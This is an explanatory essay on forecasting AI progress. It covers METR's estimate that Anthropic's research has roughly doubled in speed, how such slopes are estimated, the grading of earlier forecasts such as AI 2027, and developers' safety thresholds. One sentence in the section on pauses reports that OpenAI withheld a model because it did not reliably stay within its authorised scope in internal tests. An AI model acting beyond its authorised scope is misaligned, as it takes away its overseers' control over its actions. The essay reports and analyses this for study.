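Constantin's article is about the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. The panel says that scaling is running short of new high-quality data, that compute for frontier models costs too much, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Anthropic's filing supports that last statement for the business as a whole, although revenue is several times the cost of serving customers.

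The headline makes a stronger claim than the panel does. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve conclusions. The one about scaling is that these constraints are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". Another is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues. The panel therefore expects a change of method, like the one that followed GPT-4.5, and doesn't forecast a plateau. It is uncertain whether new methods can come as quickly as before, though AI systems that help with research might speed up the search.

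### Pauses and withheld models

Public benchmark scores can also flatten because developers choose to delay training or releases. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that in August it paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

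If scores rise 14 ECI points a year, two weeks without any training would reduce the gain by about half a point, far too little to notice. A six-month pause would reduce it by 7 points, perhaps less if researchers kept working on algorithms and new chips were ready when training resumed.

If a developer finishes a model but withholds it, capability rises inside the company while the public record stays flat. Suppose every developer began holding new models back six months longer. The public frontier would stay flat for six months, then rise at its old rate, 7 points below where it would otherwise have been. If the delay instead grew by three months every year, the public curve would rise 25% more slowly for as long as this continued, even though underlying progress had not slowed. A growing delay is harder to detect because it looks just like a technical slowdown.

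A plot of released models omits GPT-6.1 Astra, so the poor reception of GPT-6.2 is weak evidence about the best model OpenAI could build in late 2026. To distinguish a delayed release from a technical limit, forecasters need to know when developers finished training models as well as when they released them. Indexes that include unreleased models, such as Anthropic's AECI, can help, though outsiders can't run the tests. A longer gap between releases followed by an unusually large jump in performance would also suggest a delay, but only in hindsight.

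## AI-assisted research as a cause of faster progress

AI developers increasingly use their own models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up research, models can improve faster even when training compute grows no faster than before. AI research acceleration is how much AI's help speeds up AI development. Researchers can't observe what the pace would be without that help, so they compare the present pace with an earlier one and try to rule out other causes.

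Forecasters have to distinguish three quantities. Individual productivity is how much one researcher gets done in a day. The speed of research is how quickly a company finds and confirms better methods. The growth rate of capability is how fast its models improve, for example in ECI points a year.

### Why twelvefold productivity may only double growth

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, but both figures could be right.

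Suppose a research project takes 11 weeks, with 8 weeks of a researcher's own work and 3 weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as productive, the 8 weeks shrink to two-thirds of a week and the project takes 3⅔ weeks, so research is three times as fast. Suppose also that capability has been growing by 14 points a year, 7 from better methods and 7 from more compute. If methods improve three times as fast and compute grows as before, capability grows by 21 + 7 = 28 points a year, twice the old rate.

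| Researchers' productivity | Speed of research | Growth in capability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 14 points |
| 2× | 1.6× | 18 points |
| 6× | 2.5× | 25 points |
| 12× | 3× | 28 points |
| Unlimited | 3.7× | 33 points |

In this example, raising the productivity multiplier from 6 to 12 adds only 13% to growth. Anthropic's staff reported a change of about that size between Claude Mythos 5 and the newer internal model.

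The proportions in the example are invented, and a real company would change how it works. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. Trying more ideas helps only if the company has the chips to test them and some of the ideas are good.

The twelvefold figure may also be wrong. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

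Counts of code are less subjective but also hard to interpret. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that some colleagues disagree.

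Such a result can arise in a standard economic model where a researcher's output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to a power equal to its share of the researcher's time. If coding takes a third of the time, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If half of the new code is padding, the multiplier is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

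Much better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

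METR held about 15 interviews and had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on training efficiency, and figures for training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, according to its own list, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR didn't try out the unreleased models itself.

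Most of the METR team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The main public evidence is that Anthropic's scores on the AECI, its version of the ECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

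METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but the earlier trend already included steady growth in compute. Suppose, in the example above, that the 7 points a year from compute came from fourfold annual growth. For compute alone to raise total progress from 14 to 28 points a year, it would have to contribute 21 points, which would take 64-fold growth in compute every year. An increase that large would be hard to miss in the internal records that METR saw.

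### How analysts estimate a change of slope

The ratio of 1.9 compares the slopes of two lines that meet at a break date. The usual formula for such a two-piece line is

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

where t is the date of a model and T is the break date. Before T, the last term is zero and scores rise by b points a year. After T, they rise by b + c points a year, so the ratio of the slopes is (b + c) / b. For a given break date, the analyst chooses a, b and c to make the squared errors as small as possible.

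A line with a bend nearly always fits better than a straight one because it has more numbers to adjust. In its April study of four capability measures, Epoch AI chose between the two using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra number. A bend adds two numbers, its date and the change in slope. With 12 models, the bent line has to cut the total squared error by about a third to score better than the straight one.

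METR's later slope is about 29 AECI points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026). At a ratio of 1.9 between the later and earlier slopes, the earlier slope would be about 15. If these are the true rates and the pace changed in October 2025, an analyst who put the break six months later would count half a year of fast growth in the earlier period, which starts in March 2024. That period's average pace would rise from 15 to about 18 points a year, and the ratio would fall to about 1.6. Putting the break six months too early would also give about 1.6, because slow months would lower the later period's average.

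The estimate also depends on which models the analyst includes. Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in METR's report, between July and October.

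METR could date a model that was never released by when most Anthropic employees got access to it. Two models with the same score imply different growth rates if one is dated by internal access and the other by public release. Faster progress also widens the gap between public and internal models. A three-month delay between internal use and release leaves public models about 4 points behind if scores rise 15 points a year, and about 7 points behind if they rise 29 points a year.

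According to Brinsa, the 95% interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, reports that almost every version of the analysis still gave a ratio of around two. The public scores therefore make some acceleration likely, but they can't establish that the pace doubled.

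### A single jump or a slow start

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently, and Rodriguez calls his argument the strongest objection she has seen. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

A one-off jump in scores can easily look like a change of pace. Suppose scores keep rising by 15 points a year, but a model released six months after October 2025 adds an extra 6 points, which its successors keep. If a new model comes out every two months, a two-piece line that bends in October 2025 and is fitted to the first year of later models would show a slope of 22 points a year after the bend, about 1.5 times the earlier slope. A second year of models would lower the ratio to about 1.3, whereas it would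 stay near 1.5 if the pace had changed by that much.

thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single step up at Mythos with no other change in pace, but thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. dprkay's refits support a view between the two, in which a jump at Mythos is followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This also fits the scores well. Ord's and dprkay's readings both still include a substantial acceleration.

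The ratio could also be high because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled once, in late 2025, which is visible even in public ECI scores. Large-scale reasoning training may have produced gains later at Anthropic, in which case the two companies each sped up once, at different times, and the frontier did not speed up twice.

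METR found a ratio of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the second explanation is right, comparing Anthropic with other companies understates its progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli had expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced by it.

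| Analysis | Later pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord's, with a one-off jump at Mythos | about 1.4 |
| dprkay's, with a jump and a steeper slope | 1.63 |

OpenAI's results give some support to nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, but the company's internal version of the ECI has risen by only 16.4 points a year since August 2025, close to the industry's earlier pace. If AI assistance by itself doubled the pace of progress, a second acceleration should have appeared at OpenAI too. Anthropic may have better agents or use them more effectively, but outsiders don't have the evidence needed to support that explanation.

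### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's extra help. That help therefore speeds up its progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR's figures support the claim that progress has doubled more strongly than the claim that AI has doubled it.

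One reason to think AI sped up progress is that the steeper slope begins around October 2025, when, as Rodriguez notes, Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which weakens this evidence. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026, after AI's role had grown.

METR also considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs as possible causes. According to Rodriguez, these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This argument is stronger against a single breakthrough than against hiring, which can continue for years. One researcher whom METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR saw headcount data, but the public can't check how METR used it.

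All of this is hard to judge because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Rodriguez cites, says the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic left in. Critics of the AECI analysis are therefore addressing only part of METR's case, and they can't examine the rest. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

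Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one.

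Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his full reply. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

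None of these estimates covers work that is hard to grade. The AECI consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, which METR lists as a reason its estimate of the acceleration may be too high. But benchmarks can also miss progress. METR notes that AI's maths scores haven't started rising much faster, even though, according to Rodriguez, AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

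### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A better model can speed up the research that produces the next model, which can speed up research further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when AI does the development with little or no human help. Anthropic hasn't reached that point. Its staff told METR that AI mostly assists people but shows early signs of contributing autonomously. By August, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research, under human supervision.

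AI-assisted research keeps accelerating progress only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder. In the table, a company takes 12 months to make one step in capability, and the factors by which research speeds up and difficulty rises then each stay constant from step to step.

| Each step speeds up research by | Each new step takes more work by | Months for successive steps |
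|---|---|---|
| 2× | no change | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| 2× | 1.5× | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2× | 1.5× | 12, 15, 19, 23 |

Rodriguez describes the pattern in the top row when she imagines two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months. In the third row, AI makes a large difference to every step but progress never gets faster. Even in the bottom row, the company is better off with AI than without it. Evidence that AI speeds up research therefore doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

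METR's reasons for expecting weak feedback appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of part of its assessment. METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would probably have to grow a great deal to make up for both. Waiting for experiments also limits acceleration. In the 11-week example, growth can't reach two and a half times its old rate, however productive researchers become. AI could raise that limit by choosing better experiments or getting the same information from smaller ones.

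METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR examined each one.

In his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argued that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks. If so, a given gain in benchmark scores speeds up research less than the scores suggest, and the feedback is weaker. METR's assessment doesn't settle the matter, because one would expect a doubled but constant pace from the third row of the table after a single earlier speed-up. METR does mention signs that some growth rates have recently increased again.

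One year of scores is too short a record to distinguish a constant pace from a rising one. If two companies start the year with the same score, and one gains 29 points at an even rate while the other speeds up steadily from 22 points a year to 36, their scores will never differ by more than 1.75 points during that year.

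## How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed surprised many AI forecasters. According to thezvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. It is hard to say whether he was wrong. At METR's central estimate, AI's help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, well above his range. But METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 times, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, its help alone would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is within his range.

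### What makes a forecast gradable

To be gradable, a forecast needs a measure, a date, a probability or an interval, and a resolution rule, which sets who decides the outcome and from what evidence. For example, someone might give an 80% chance that the highest ECI score Epoch AI lists on 31 December 2027 will be between 175 and 193, provided that Epoch AI still sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single outcome can't show whether 80% was the right probability, but over many such forecasts, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside their intervals.

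Elon Musk predicted that in 2025 AI would probably be smarter than any single human. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on LessWrong, grades this as mostly false but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. Aidan McLau made a much clearer prediction, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize maths problem in 2025. None did. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. McLau's score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

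Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had to write its own definition before estimating the probability of this at about 6%. That estimate predates METR's assessment. Redwood also wishes Anthropic had made intermediate predictions that people could have checked before the final date.

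### Tests that change before the deadline

Even a well-worded question can become unanswerable if someone changes the measure it depends on. In the 2025 forecasting survey, which had 421 respondents, the median forecast was a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI then removed the category from its safety framework, so the question has no answer.

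Changing a benchmark's tasks can reverse the answer to a forecasting question after the fact. Suppose forecasters had been asked whether any model released by August 2025 would have a time horizon of more than three hours. Based on GPT-5's results, the answer would be no on METR's original tasks, yes on Time Horizon 1.1 and too close to call after METR's March correction. No one could have settled whether the record would pass 40 hours by June 2026, because METR's tasks couldn't measure horizons that long.

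The harness matters as much. A question about whether any model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026 would resolve yes with the Provider Adapter harness and no with the Standard one.

### Graded forecasts of scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table compares the combined forecasts for those two with some median forecasts from the 2025 survey.

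| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |

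The MATH forecast was far too low, even after allowing for the S-curve. The forecasters expected a gain of about 0.7 units of ability relative to difficulty from the best score at the time, 6.9%, but the actual gain was 2.6. Two of the four outcomes fell outside their 90% intervals. On a test of resistance to manipulated images, though, progress was slower than they expected.

The size of the MATH error depended heavily on the deadline. Google announced Minerva, the model with the record score, at the very end of June 2022, and reported that the best published score until then was 6.9%. If the deadline had been a week earlier, the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. Steinhardt's contest also collected forecasts for June 2023, 2024 and 2025, and using several dates is a good way to guard against this kind of accident.

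The accurate forecasts in the 2025 survey call for some caution too. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model's results on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but only for the original, faulty version of the test.

Respondents did worse on OpenAI's other risk ratings. The median probabilities of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to tell much about skill, though.

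The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). Its panelists forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. The forecast was probably much too low, but a formal grade depends on which problem set the question specified. The institute also asked about the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. METR changed its tasks in both January and November, so the grade for that question will depend on which version of the tasks counts.

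### How AI 2027 was graded

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it has dates and numbers throughout. Its authors thought slower progress was more likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with reality and put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. But scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

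The average also depends on the weights. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%, but the AI Futures Project averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. In August 2026 it raised its estimate to 70–90% and used 75% as its working figure. The team had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions from the calculation, which may explain part of the rise.

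One component of the first grading, the speedup that AI gives to software research, scored only 17%. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a team member explained that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speedup itself, not of how fast it was growing. For example, if the scenario had the speedup rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year and it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.35, the actual increase would be 83% of the predicted one. But measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.3, the increase would be only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted one.

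By late 2026, the scenario's errors ran in both directions:

- **Task length:** A central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model had the 80% time horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's is 4 to 7 hours, as its 50% horizon suggests, that is four to five doublings short, or 15 to 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam's comparison with internal company data gives a larger gap.
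- **Revenue:** The scenario had the leading company earning $55 billion a year by 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year.
- **Help with research:** The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If half of all progress comes from compute, that would make overall progress about 1.45 times as fast, less than the 1.7 that METR's estimate implies.

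A single pace for the whole scenario hides these differences, and using it to move dates assumes that the pace stays constant. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

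### Why forecasters moved apart

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the date that users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted for "weakly general AI" moved later, while the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier.

The two groups were forecasting different events. The Metaculus question requires one system to pass several tests, including the video game Montezuma's Revenge and a Turing test modelled on the Loebner Prize, a defunct contest. AI could become far better at research without anyone giving one system all those tests. Forecasters therefore have a reason to choose a later date each month that passes without a qualifying result, which may explain some of the drift. The AI Futures Project instead forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

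People also read the same scores differently. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. He had thought much faster growth was possible, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, partly because his team found errors in its model and partly because METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down.

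Using its new tasks, METR then estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included METR's new tasks, new models and a lower estimate of the capability needed.

Forecasts can also differ because people disagree about a single number. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple model based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

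months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂( (uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1) )

Kokotajlo uses a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These values give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. In the table, the required uplift stays at 20 and the other two values vary.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
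| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (upper METR trial result) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (lower METR trial result) | 5 months | April 2030 |

Choosing between a staff survey and a trial can move the date by up to two and a half years. Raising the uplift needed from 20 to 32 would add less than four months. The three authors' overall medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070.

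### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's report changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

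Lifland and colleagues' own model had not predicted this evidence. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. One of their new methods keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027. That date relies on a small, extreme set of simulations from a model that had just forecast badly. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and they are a better guide until the team works out what went wrong. The team calls its search for the error highly preliminary.

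In August the team had been encouraged that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates. This agreement was only weak evidence that the dates were right, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complains that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's redacted report "is missing too much". The sceptic has a point about the size of the change, because at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would hardly have surprised anyone.

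The new forecast may also be impossible to grade. It depends on a company's preferences, which outsiders can't observe, and it applies only if nobody deliberately slows development. OpenAI has already paused some training. If longer pauses follow and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters can fairly say their condition wasn't met.

### Whether the errors run one way

Most groups underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. He includes his own forecasts from March 2025 among the underestimates. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since the progress they expected in six months took six to 18 months. The slower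 end of that range is a third of the pace they predicted, which is a large error for anyone planning by their forecasts.

These underestimates are not independent. One development, such as reasoning training, can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so ten forecasts may all be too low because forecasters failed to anticipate that one development. Forecasts will also tend to look too cautious in a review that covers 18 months of fast progress.

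The errors differ more clearly by subject. Forecasters underestimated revenue and scores on several benchmarks, but overestimated public concern about technology. The AI Futures Project also overestimated public concern and calls this its biggest error. *AI 2027* predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but the team has seen no sign of that. Forecasters with short and long timelines did about equally well in the 2025 survey, so skill at predicting next year's scores is weak evidence for anyone's views about the next decade.

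Long-range forecasts can go wrong even when the reasoning is good. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it. Its central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of the report's premises held up but that its date was about twenty years too late. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so this judgment compares the report with current opinion rather than with an outcome. Errors in estimated growth rates can produce such a gap. For example, a trillionfold increase in effective compute would take about 25 years at threefold annual growth and 12 years at tenfold.

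### Rules for the next forecast

A forecaster should predict several measures together, because the lesson from *AI 2027* depends on whether one looks at task length or revenue. A useful set would include a combined index, a time horizon and a success rate from real work. Each forecast should specify the test edition, the harness, the organisation that runs the test, and what happens if that organisation changes or withdraws it.

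Forecast intervals need to be wider near a benchmark's ceiling to allow for faulty items. Suppose a forecaster expects the best model's ability to be between 2 and 4 units above a benchmark's difficulty. The S-curve turns this into a score of 88% to 98%. If correct answers are marked wrong on 16% of the items, the range becomes 74% to 82%. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the items are faulty needs an interval from 74% to 98%.

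Epoch AI's cross-validation found that several trend curves predicted about equally well, so forecasters should not rely on just one. If a steady trend gives a 10% chance of reaching some level by the end of 2027 and an accelerating trend gives 60%, a forecaster who finds them equally plausible should average the two and forecast 35%.

It also helps to write down beforehand what evidence would change the forecast, and by how much. Suppose that in August someone gave a 15% chance that AI was already speeding up progress sharply, and thought a report like METR's would be 60% likely in that case and 10% likely otherwise. After the report, the probability should rise to about 51%. If noisy scores and redactions made such a report 30% likely even without a sharp speedup, the probability should rise only to about 26%. Much of the disagreement in November was about how likely such a report was without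 a sharp speedup, and few people had written down their estimates.

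## What uncertain readings mean for safety thresholds

Misjudging when a model could help someone build a weapon is a more serious error than getting the date of a benchmark record wrong, because the developer may finish such a model before safeguards for it are ready. To avoid this, developers and lawmakers set capability thresholds in advance and attach duties to them.

A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. An alert level is a lower level of capability at which preparation of those safeguards must begin. Lead time is the time from the decision to start preparing until the safeguards work. If the lead time is six months, a developer that waits for proof that its model has crossed the threshold before preparing must either stop using the model for six months or use it without adequate safeguards.

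### How the frameworks use test results

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with safety thresholds. All three describe the thresholds mainly in words, by what a model could do or help people do, so someone has to judge what a test score implies. The frameworks differ in how they handle doubt about that judgment.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards if it could show that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's danger thresholds. Anthropic had also pledged to stop training past a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026.

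Anthropic explains in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it argues from all its evidence how large the risks are. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, sets out what Anthropic still promises regardless of what its competitors do. For chemical and biological weapons, it will keep at least its existing protections, including automatic filters on dangerous requests. For automated research, it will pursue the goals in a public roadmap. Anthropic's reason for promising less is that if careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

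The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Automated tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, and experts check the results with slower assessments. Anthropic's reports leave cyberattacks out of their core list of dangers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone might not be catastrophic enough to include.

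Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs each threshold with early-warning tests and an alert level, a score at which a model might reach the threshold before the next round of testing. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for cyberattacks but not the threshold itself. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) explicitly requires developers who sign it to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They can give their estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts, but they have to state their assumptions and uncertainties.

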